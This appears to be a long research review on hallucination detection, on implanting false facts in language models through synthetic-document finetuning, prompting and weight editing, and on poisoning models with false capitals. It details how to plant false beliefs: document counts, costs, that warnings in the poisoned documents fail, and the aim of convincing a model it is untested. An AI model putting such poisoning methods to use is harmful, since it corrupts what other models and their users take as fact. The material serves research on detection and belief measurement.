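Any of these measures can be used to distinguish guesses from recalled facts when ρ is 0, but the gap is small when ρ is 0.9. Real models recall facts imperfectly, and if their probabilities for facts they know range from 80% to 100%, for example, the guesses at ρ = 0.9 fall inside that range.

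The guess is also sensible. Given 1,000 new people from the same population, the model would guess correctly for about 901 and incorrectly for about 99, with the same confidence each time. Nothing in the names distinguishes the 99 wrong guesses from the others, so no measure of confidence could identify them.

### How detection fell

The researchers trained small models similar to GPT-2 on 50 short descriptions of each of 10,000 people, then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of those people. For the detection test, they took 2,000 people from the training text and created an unknown counterpart for each by changing only the middle name. They asked the models where each person was born and counted the answers about the unknown people as hallucinations, so strictly speaking, the test measures whether a detector can tell known people from made-up ones.

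They scored each detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three right ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike the F1 score of the medical knowledge graph, AUROC doesn't rise just because most of the test answers are wrong.

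Some detectors worked well when ρ was 0, but their AUROC fell sharply as ρ rose, and at 0.9 most were unreliable. Wang and colleagues plot these results without giving exact values, but they do give a number for one variant, which linked a fixed question wording, instead of a surname, to questions about people's professions. In that variant, perplexity had an AUROC of about 1.0 with no link, and it collapsed as the link grew stronger.

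The models' answers about unknown people also matched the surname's city more often as ρ rose, which confirms that the models were using the surname. Detection failed in the same way when the researchers further trained SmolLM2, an existing open model with 1.7 billion weights, on the invented people.

### Larger models and training to refuse

One possible solution is to train the model to admit ignorance. Wang and colleagues added questions about unseen people to the finetuning data, with "I don't know" as the correct answer. They then tested models with about 100 million to 1 billion weights on 5,000 known people and 5,000 unknown people with similar names.

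As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and answered fewer questions about known people correctly. Larger models did no better. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from models answering "I don't know" about people in their training text, rather than giving false answers.

A likely explanation is that a model memorises less about individuals when surnames already predict their attributes. It then has less information for telling people in its training data from people who weren't, so it makes mistakes in both directions.

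A billion weights is small for a language model, so this experiment alone can't show that size never helps. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 72 billion weights. They called an error self-consistent if 15 repeated answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. Larger Llama and Qwen models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more, though they made far fewer other errors. The study doesn't establish what caused the self-consistent errors, and some may be absorbed errors rather than spurious associations.

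### The test on GPT-5 and other real models

Nobody can set ρ for a commercial model, so Wang and colleagues estimated the strength of associations from Wikipedia. They asked each model every question in SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, ten times. A language model then picked out the names and other entities in each question and in its most common answer. For each question and answer, they divided the number of Wikipedia articles containing both the question's entities and the answer's by the number containing either. They sorted the questions into five groups by this ratio.

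One question asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The overlap between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer is 0.0785, about eight times its overlap with the right answer, which is 0.0099.

The researchers used GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 through their developers' interfaces and measured only self-consistency and self-rated confidence for these two models. Both measures rose with overlap. But the averages appear to combine right and wrong answers, and a model should be more confident on questions it gets right more often, so they are weak evidence that GPT-5's errors are hard to detect.

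The evidence is better for two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B. The researchers tested perplexity, entropy, an attention-based score and linear probes as detectors on both models, and every detector's AUROC fell as overlap rose. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance.

### Whether co-occurrence marks a spurious association

Co-occurrence is a doubtful substitute for ρ because the words in true facts also occur together, which is why Kang and Choi could recover so many facts from counts alone. A high count suggests a spurious association only if a wrong answer has a higher count than the right one. In Kang and Choi's data, GPT-J gave Tim Mitchell's birthplace as London, which appears with his name in 246 documents, instead of Detroit, which appears with it in 19. Wang and colleagues compare the two counts for Adve but not when they sort the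 questions into groups.

Frequency can create such a preference. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, further trained three open models on facts about pairs of invented people. The people in each pair shared some facts, but one of these facts appeared more often with one person than with the other. The more uneven the exposure, the more strongly the fact led the models to favour the person it had appeared with more often, even though it was true of both.

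A more direct approach is to measure whether an answer depends on the name in the question. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using Llama 3 (8 billion weights) and Mistral (7 billion). They gave each model 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They blocked the connections that carry information from the name to the position where the model produces its answer, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed.

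The researchers classed a wrong answer as associated with the name if its probabilities changed more than the average for right answers, and as unassociated otherwise. "Chicago" would be an associated answer for Obama, who was born in Honolulu but has strong links to Chicago. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from right answers.

| Detector | Llama 3, associated errors | Llama 3, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
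|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person or thing named | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Probe on the name's activations | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on the last token's activations | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

The detectors can show whether a model is drawing on something it has learned about the name, but they are poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The two kinds of answer look similar partly because the sorting rule selects wrong answers that depend on the name about as much as right ones do. However, they also looked alike when the researchers disrupted other parts of the model.

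Training the model to refuse had the same difficulty. After Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it had answered with unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind but only 28% of those it had answered with associated errors. That was about as often as it refused questions it had previously answered correctly (29.5%). Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors to only 33%.

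In the same study, 5% of Llama 3's answers about the least-read Wikipedia subjects were right and 1% were associated errors. For the most-read subjects, 52% were right and 14% were associated errors. Both rates rise with exposure, so a high popularity or co-occurrence count can't be used to distinguish right answers from associated errors.

### Why generalising creates the problem

Wang and colleagues also proved a result about the conflict between learning patterns and detecting guesses. In their mathematical model, points spread evenly over a sphere stand for people, and each point has a label of +1 or -1. In some regions, the location predicts the label 99% of the time, as a surname might predict a birthplace. In the rest, the two labels are equally likely, so the only way to know a point's label is to memorise it.

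The predictor is kernel regression, which estimates a new point's label from the training points' labels, usually giving nearby points more weight. Confidence is measured by the output's distance from zero. Where location predicts the label, the average label is 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98 on one side and -0.98 on the other.

The theorem concerns predictors that fit every training label exactly and still predict new points well. With enough data, their output for a new point in a predictable region is very likely to be close to 0.98 or -0.98. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 will therefore accept the guess as knowledge. A predictor can avoid this if each training point affects almost no output except its own. It then outputs zero for nearly every new point, so its guesses are easy to spot, but it has learned no general pattern.

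The proof assumes a smooth pattern and kernels with particular mathematical properties. It also assumes that either the number of dimensions grows with the amount of data or the kernel has a narrow spike added to it. It extends to neural networks only when they are so wide that their training behaves like kernel regression, and ordinary language models don't necessarily behave that way.

Detection is possible even within the mathematical model. The predictor outputs exactly 1 or -1 for the points it has memorised, so a threshold of 0.99, which is higher than the theorem covers, could separate them from guesses near 0.98. The theorem also doesn't rule out a separate signal, such as a record of which names appeared in the training text.

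### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Some published scores for detectors are too high. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Progress* that many evaluations use word overlap with a reference answer to judge whether an answer is right, a method that often disagrees with human judgement. When they used measures closer to human judgement, the performance of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%.

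Detectors also tend to find the less dangerous failures. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. For errors that persisted under every rephrasing, as a guess based on a surname probably would, internal signals were more informative than signals from the output. The paper recommends about ten rephrasings to identify such errors, since that gave labels close to those from 30.

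Newer models' confidence ratings are still unreliable. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models chose between two candidate answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose wrongly in 2.6% of cases where it had learned about both candidates, and GPT-5.2 in 6.3%. Models usually gave lower confidence ratings to wrong answers than to right ones, but the ratings for wrong answers were often still high. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that when GPT-6 Sol checked text for hallucinations, its mistakes were concentrated at the highest confidence level.

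One improvement is to use a second model. Tan and colleagues had another model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's activations, and combined the two probes' scores. For Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. (Semantic entropy scored 0.46, but it could hardly do better on errors selected because the answers always agreed.)

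The method helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The method should help less when models share an error because they trained on the same text, as may be the case for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with "vegetative electron microscopy".

Tong and colleagues tried removing the misleading word. In one example, a model had to choose which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars. The answer is Stewart, because Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, but the model chose Clapton. The researchers suggest that the record label's stronger association with Clapton outweighed the clue about the All-Stars.

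The detector first neutralises each keyword in turn and measures how the model's preference between the two candidates changes. It then deletes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the rest. If the deleted keyword was misleading, the model can rely on the remaining clue and tends to switch to the right answer. If the original answer was right, deleting the clue that supported it usually leaves the model undecided. A classifier trained on these patterns then predicts whether the original answer was wrong. The detector needs the deletion step because keywords influenced right answers about as strongly as wrong ones.

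On questions about scientists where Llama 3.1 8B had demonstrably learned the relevant facts, the detector had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.52 for semantic entropy. Without retraining, the detector scored 0.93 on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. It scored 0.79 on the full set of scientist questions, which included those where the model had not learned the facts.

The researchers' explanation may be incomplete, because the detector's best score was 0.95, on a set of trivia questions called TriviaQA, where they attribute only 11% of the errors to misleading words in the question. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a second candidate answer, so an outsider could not use it on GPT-5 without changing it.

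Deleting a misleading clue helps less with the invented people. It works when the right answer is already in the model's weights, but a model whose training data included nothing about a person has no birthplace to recover. External evidence is more promising for them. When Tong and colleagues gave a fact-checking program the scientists' full profiles and had it compare the two candidates, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the full set of scientist questions.

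## Implanted false facts: measuring how deeply a model holds them

Researchers can judge a test for wrong associations only if they know what the model has learned, and with commercial models they rarely do. They can get around this by implanting a falsehood, which means training a model on a claim they know is false, and then running the test. They still have to find out whether the model treats the claim like the rest of its knowledge or only repeats it when asked.

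Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to measure this difference, which they call belief depth. A deeply held claim affects the model's work on other tasks (generality), survives challenges (robustness) and looks like a true statement in the model's activations (internal representation). They implanted 24 false facts, mostly in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.3. Many of these facts contradict something the model had already learned, whereas the invented countries and people in earlier experiments were new to the models.

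Safety researchers also have practical reasons to implant falsehoods. They might want to convince a model that nobody is testing it, or replace its knowledge of something dangerous with a plausible error.

### Prompting, editing and synthetic documents

The simplest of the three methods that Slocum and colleagues compared is to state the false fact in a system prompt, the text that a developer places before a conversation. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 convincing system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.

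The second method edits the weights directly. A program called AlphaEdit looks for the layer that stores a fact and changes that layer's weights so that the representation of "the optimal temperature for cake baking" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. It makes only changes that hardly affect a reference set of other facts. Each edit links one short subject to one short answer, so the researchers had to break longer stories into single-sentence claims.

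The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model further on machine-written documents that all treat the claim as true. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world where the claim is true, including reasons and consequences. A language model then lists suitable types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, thinks of ideas for each type, and writes and revises the documents. For each fact, the researchers used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost roughly $80 to generate.

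They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these two measures, the finetuned model tended to bring up the false fact in answers about other subjects.

### Four classes of falsehood

| Class | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
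| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days |

The cutoff is the date when the model's training text ends. That text covers the real Kansas vote, in which the amendment failed, but contains nothing about the tariffs.

High scores in the last class are weak evidence of successful implanting. The false facts in this class reverse surprising real events, so the false version often seemed more plausible even to the unmodified model. The unmodified model also declined to answer half of the direct questions about these events, compared with 20% for the finetuned model. The reported rates exclude these refusals. The list may also contain an error, because its entry on the June 2025 attacks on Minnesota lawmakers describes what really happened.

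### The 450°F cake

One of the egregious facts is that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F for cakes. The usual temperature is 350°F. The false account also recommends frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract.

The first test is a direct question about baking. Claude Sonnet 4 grades the answer by reading descriptions of the true and false versions and deciding which one the answer fits. If it can't tell, the answer doesn't count.

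Slocum and colleagues test generality without asking the model about the temperature. They ask it to write code for a smart oven and answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakery kitchens. They also ask it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. A model that has absorbed the false fact should reason that hotter ovens wear out sooner and cost more to maintain. The finetuned model did use 450°F in such an estimate.

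The scoring rule matters here because many reasonable budgets never mention a temperature. The grader is instructed to class these as ambiguous, so they are excluded from the calculation. Suppose 70 of 100 budgets mention no distinguishing detail, 24 use 450°F and 6 use 350°F. The reported rate would be 24/30, or 80%, although only 24% of the budgets contain the error.

An answer can also agree with an implanted false fact without that fact affecting the result. Another false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices at Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked for the annual tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the false theory and estimated $23 million, the edited model didn't mention it and estimated $23.4 million, and the model finetuned on documents mentioned it and estimated $66 million. One answer from each model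 can't show a pattern, but comparing the estimates with an unmodified model's would usefully supplement the grader's verdict.

In the debate test, Claude Sonnet 4 argues against the false fact over four turns. Finetuned models usually kept to the implanted version, though they abandoned some of the egregious facts. The paper reports results by class of fact, with no separate result for the cake, and its sample debates are about the Kansas vote. In those, the finetuned model defended the false claim that the amendment passed to the end, while the prompted model conceded that its story was "problematic".

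The debate is a fairly mild challenge, at least in the published example. The opponent mostly argued that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow for such rapid legal changes, which would be a poor argument even if the result were real. It never told the finetuned model that voters had rejected the amendment.

For the last test, the researchers implanted the cake fact in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. Before answering, the model wrote nearly 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). It noted that 350°F is common advice, but still settled on 450°F.

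Longer reasoning didn't help much with other facts either. The researchers tried four ways of extending it on six facts, and none consistently reduced the rate of false answers. They extended the reasoning to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself. The model switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth for egregious falsehoods and away from it for more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward a model for questioning what it already treats as known.

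### Results for the three methods

Slocum and colleagues report most of the rates in bar charts without exact values, but the main differences are large enough to describe in words.

| Test | Prompting | Weight editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Usually used the false fact | Mostly failed | Usually used the false fact |
| Warning that the model was finetuned on something false | Large drop | Little left to lose | Slight drop |
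| Finding the error in a text that states the false fact | Often found it | Mostly gave the true version | Usually missed it, except for the least plausible facts |
| Four-turn debate | Often gave up the false fact | Mostly gave the true version | Usually kept the false fact |

Egregious facts did worst in most of these tests. A model could also pass one test and fail another. After training on the inverse cube law, one model used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A tester who used only one of these prompts would have wrongly predicted the model's response to the other. Separate tests are needed to find out whether correct direct answers predict correct decisions.

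### What makes a false fact take hold

The finetuning experiments also show which features of training text matter for implanting a false fact, which is relevant to errors that models learn by accident. Models typically began giving false answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. Training on more documents continued to help implant egregious falsehoods.

The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. The resulting models performed almost the same on direct questions, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with invented countries, but the models trained on more varied documents used the false fact much more on indirect tasks.

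Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody produced similar results. The researchers also added warnings to the documents. One version put a notice at the top of each document that began "This is a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data", and another listed the false details. These warnings weakened the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model could easily identify the documents as untrustworthy if asked. The jokes and admissions in the bixonimania preprints might therefore do little to protect a model trained on them.

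The probability the model assigned to the false answer before implantation was the best predictor of success. The model's initial log probabilities on two-option questions explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Its ratings of each fact's plausibility predicted success less well.

### Standard and adversarial truth probes

A model might learn to repeat a falsehood while its activations still mark the statement as false. To check for this, the researchers used linear probes. A truth probe takes the list of activations $a$ at the end of a statement and computes

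$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

where training chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The probe adds up the activations, each multiplied by its weight, and reads a high total as "true". In effect, $w$ is one direction in the space of possible activations.

The researchers trained the standard probe on 200 simple statements about whether something belongs to a category, such as whether a named Colombian airline is a company. None concerned the implanted facts. They then turned each question about an implanted fact into two statements, one true and one false. For example, one statement gave 450°F and the other 350°F. They counted the probe as misled if it classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

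Whether falsehoods were implanted by prompting or synthetic documents, the standard probe classified most of them as true, except the most egregious ones. For finetuned models, this suggests that the falsehood had replaced the true version instead of existing alongside it. But prompted models often dropped the same claims under pressure, so a "true" reading doesn't prove that a claim is deeply held. Such a probe also can't find absorbed errors by itself, because it detects what the model treats as true, which includes those errors.

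The adversarial probe is a harder test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one model, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. The test also included 20 facts that they had not implanted. They trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The implanted true facts are a control, because without them the probe could succeed by recognising anything the model had learned from synthetic documents.

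This probe caught most of the false facts but missed some that were implanted with synthetic documents: all those dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated shortly before it. For the facts it missed, the researchers found no direction that both separated the falsehoods from genuine knowledge and worked on facts the probe hadn't seen.

The result for events after the cutoff is unsurprising. The training text didn't include the true version, so nothing in the model's weights could mark the false one as wrong. The three earlier events are more informative because the training text did cover what really happened. But an 8-billion-parameter model may still have learned little about the more obscure ones, such as the supposed extinction of Jedek, a language of the Malay Peninsula.

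An adversarial probe may flag an implanted fact even if the model believes it. To see what one such probe relied on, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into parts that people can often interpret. As expected, some of the parts responded to conspiracy theories and false claims about history. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to words that mark something as normal or surprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have detected that style. Because of the same quirk, the models often named the implanted fact when asked whether they held any surprising beliefs.

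Natural errors are most comparable to the plausible implanted facts. A mistake that many documents repeat and few contradict would probably resemble the implanted facts that escaped detection. Training an adversarial probe also requires a set of known falsehoods in the same model, which a tester looking for unknown errors doesn't have.

### A model trained to accept facts from its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would accept any fact placed in a special tag in its system prompt. They finetuned Qwen3-8B on about half a million documents covering roughly 1,000 invented facts. Each document followed a tag containing its fact, so the model learned to write as if the tagged statement were true. The training also included true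 facts and ordinary questions, to stop the model from treating the tag as a sign of falsehood or from mentioning irrelevant facts.

The researchers then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training. An answer counted towards the belief rate only if it followed the tagged fact and neither the answer nor the model's written reasoning cited the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model. In a series of separate runs, it reached 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that don't cite the prompt, about 0.54 with 100 facts and 0.76 with 4,000, so the rates above may include some answers that cite it.

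To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle layers into the words those activations make more likely. They applied the lens at the end of the tag and counted how many of its top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count.

| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
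|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained on tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The training almost eliminated the difference between false and true facts. Models finetuned in the usual way on a single falsehood averaged 0.006 for their own fact and 0.324 for other false facts. The contrast makes the measure more credible, because those models still showed signs of recognising falsehoods they hadn't trained on.

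A low count might also mean that training had altered the activations so much that the lens no longer worked, but the researchers fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. They also put simple false statements in the system prompt without the tag, where the model was not supposed to accept them. The average count still fell, from 1.74 in the original model to between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. Part of the change therefore seems to be a general loss of the signal for false statements in system prompts.

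Training also made the model more likely to maintain the false fact when challenged. The researchers told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted its answer. The original model, with the false fact in the tag, still asserted it at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. A further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for following the fact without citing the prompt, raised this to 55%.

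If the lens measures disbelief, the model should give up facts with higher counts more easily. It did so after reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of -0.37), but not before (0.03). The researchers also warn that reinforcement learning may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without making it accept the facts any more deeply. Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are another reason for caution, because it followed about 90% of the tagged facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

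### Whether this is belief

The strongest objection to these measures is that a model playing a role might pass them. One critic tested this by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly. The model scored 100% on four direct tests from earlier work on synthetic documents. Adding a warning that it had been finetuned on something false hardly changed the result. Since a model can pass these tests by following an instruction, they can't show on their own that it holds a false fact any more deeply than that.

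Slocum and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. Their pretending model also did well on direct questions, but gave the false version much less often when told to examine its own reasoning. The two experiments used different facts and wording, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

A second comparison gives better evidence. The researchers described situations in which acting on the false fact would cause harm, which gave the pretending model a reason to stop. On the subtle facts and those before the cutoff, it chose the false version far less often than the finetuned model did.

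The critic tried a similar test with the claim that bleach is a good sports drink. Neither the finetuned model nor the one pretending to believe the claim scored well. The result is inconclusive because the finetuned model had also done poorly on direct questions, so the implanting had probably failed. The critic later saw another model give harmful answers in a scenario it recognised as fictional, so the prospect of giving harmful answers doesn't reliably stop a model from role-playing either.

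Training can also help distinguish believing a false fact from pretending to. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a model on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer gave the false answers. But training on documents that only carried a warning implanted most of the facts, so the finetuned models were probably not just learning to pretend.

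The comparison with system prompts has a different problem. A prompted model is instructed to accept the fact, and the robustness test adds an instruction to doubt it. If the model then gives the true answer, it may just be following the second instruction. The finetuned model has no conflicting instructions, because its false fact is in the weights. The test therefore shows that prompting is easier to reverse, but comparing the two drops isn't a neutral way to measure belief.

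The researchers tried to make the prompting baseline strong. They chose the best of 20 prompts, and also tried adding 20 sample exchanges and pasting in the whole false account, but neither worked better. Moving the instruction to doubt from the system prompt to the user's message made little difference.

Finetuned models also change their answers when text in the prompt is authoritative enough. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the true version, they gave the false answer much less often. But a search result supporting the falsehood shifted the unmodified model toward the false answer by a comparable amount, even though that model had learned the true version. This is another reason to switch search off when testing for absorbed errors.

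Much of the disagreement is about what "belief" means. Slocum and colleagues draw partly on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system has a belief if assuming it does helps predict its behavior. Sutradhar and Roger use the word only to mean that a model behaves as if it believes the fact, and they don't claim that a model believes facts about its own situation. Under either definition, if a model played a role and never dropped it, that would be hard to distinguish from belief. The practical question is whether the model abandons the claim in some situation that matters, and no finite set of tests can rule that out.

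### Effects on related and unrelated statements

A small replication on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights tested whether implanted facts change a model's treatment of related statements. The three falsehoods were the cake recipe, a new dwarf planet, and arithmetic that varies by location. For each one, the experimenter wrote 20 statements that would be more likely if it were true, such as a claim that schools had updated their science lessons after the planet's discovery. A truth probe gave each statement a probability of being true before and after finetuning.

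| False fact | 3 billion weights: the fact itself | 3 billion weights: related statements | 8 billion weights: the fact itself | 8 billion weights: related statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | -0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | -0.06 |
| Variable arithmetic | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the smaller model, the related statements moved in the expected direction each time. In the larger one, only the arithmetic falsehood clearly affected related statements. The planet falsehood is a poor test, since the probe already gave it a probability of 0.85 or more before training. The cake result is better evidence, and it suggests that a model can shift sharply on a fact without shifting on its consequences. It doesn't directly contradict the oven estimates, which came from a much larger model and measured written answers.

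Finetuning on falsehoods also affected unrelated statements. In the 8-billion-weight model, the probe's average probability for plainly true statements was 0.88 higher than for plainly false ones before finetuning, and 0.67 to 0.78 higher afterward. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar side effect when they asked models whether invented rivers, companies and minerals were real. Qwen3-8B's average probability for "real" rose from 0.8% to 34% after ordinary finetuning on a single false fact, but only to 12% after their tag-based training.

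This means that new errors in a finetuned model may not come from the implanted claim itself. Finetuning on mathematical reasoning also narrowed the gap between true and false statements to 0.75, about as much as the false documents did, while finetuning on neutral conversations left it almost unchanged.

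## False capitals and the Australian bushfires: right answers followed by wrong decisions

Studies of false training text usually measure only how a model answers questions about the false fact. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models on plausible misinformation. At poisoning ratios of 50% to 100%, more than 55% of the models' responses switched from the correct fact to the false one. People also use models to write briefings and make decisions, where a single fact is only one of the things that shape the answer. Slocum and colleagues included such tasks in their tests of belief depth, which required a model grader to judge whether each answer relied on the implanted fact.

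In October 2026, Tian and Rizoiu published a test that measures, without a grader, how wrong associations affect a model's decisions. They found a difference, which they call an audit gap, between how a model answers direct questions about a fact and what it does when a task depends on that fact. A model can give the false answer to every direct question but rarely act on it, or give the right answer and still make the wrong decision.

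### Guess the Capital

The researchers trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For two small Qwen2.5 models, they added 1,000 false statements about the capital of each of 11 countries and kept 465 true statements per country. Each matched control was trained on text that gave the true capital in the same 1,000 places. False statements made up about 35% of the poisoned text, far more than any real web collection would contain.

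The trained model then answers questions in a game called Guess the Capital. Each board has eight city cards: the true capital, the false capital from training and six others. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees the whole board and isn't told that its answers lead to a decision. The program always follows the same rule, so if it picks a different card on the same board, the model's answers must have changed. The training text contains nothing about the game.

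The model doesn't write its answers. The researchers compute the log probability of "true" minus that of "false" for the four named cities, then do the same for the other four, and combine the two differences:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\ell_{\text{named}} - \ell_{\text{others}})}}$$

Suppose "true" leads by 1 for the named cities and by 3 for the others. The lead is smaller for the named cities, so P(yes) is 0.27 and the answer counts as "no", even though "true" leads both times. The subtraction cancels any general bias toward the word "true".

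### One board worked by hand

Each card has a codeword of seven digits, one for each question. A 1 means the question names the card. Any two codewords differ in exactly four places. This example uses eight codewords from the University of Luxembourg's *Linear Codes*.

| Card | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (true) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Berlin (false) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
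| Oslo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Madrid | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vienna | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lisbon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the model has learned that the capital is Paris, it answers no, yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, these answers form 0110011, the codeword for Paris. When some answers are wrong, the program picks the card whose codeword differs from the answers in the fewest digits.

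| Wrong answers | Digits received | Differences from Paris | Differences from Berlin | Differences from Oslo | Card picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0110011 | 0 | 4 | 4 | Paris |
| Q2 | 0010011 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Paris |
| Q2, Q3 | 0000011 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| Q2, Q3, Q4 | 0001011 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Berlin |
| Q2, Q3, Q7 | 0000010 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Oslo |

One wrong answer does no harm, because the digits still differ from every other codeword in at least three places. Two wrong answers can produce a tie, which the program breaks using how strongly the model preferred each answer.

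Only Q2 to Q5 can distinguish Paris from Berlin, because Q1 names neither city and Q6 and Q7 name both. Berlin beats Paris only if the model gives the answer that fits Berlin on at least three of those four questions, or on two if the tie-break favours Berlin. In the last row, the model gives Berlin's answer twice and gets Q7 wrong, even though Q7 has the same answer for both cities. The program then picks Oslo, which none of the false statements linked to France, so a false fact can lead to a wrong decision that looks unrelated to it.

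### Results on eight models

For the direct probe, Tian and Rizoiu used the two-candidate formula given earlier to compare the true and false capitals after five sentence openings per country. The table shows averages over five training runs for each model, with 1,000 added statements per country.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct probes, poisoned | False card picked, control | False card picked, poisoned | True card picked, control | True card picked, poisoned |
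|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% | 5.6% | 88.7% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% | 91.4% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 84.7% | 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
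| Kimi-Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

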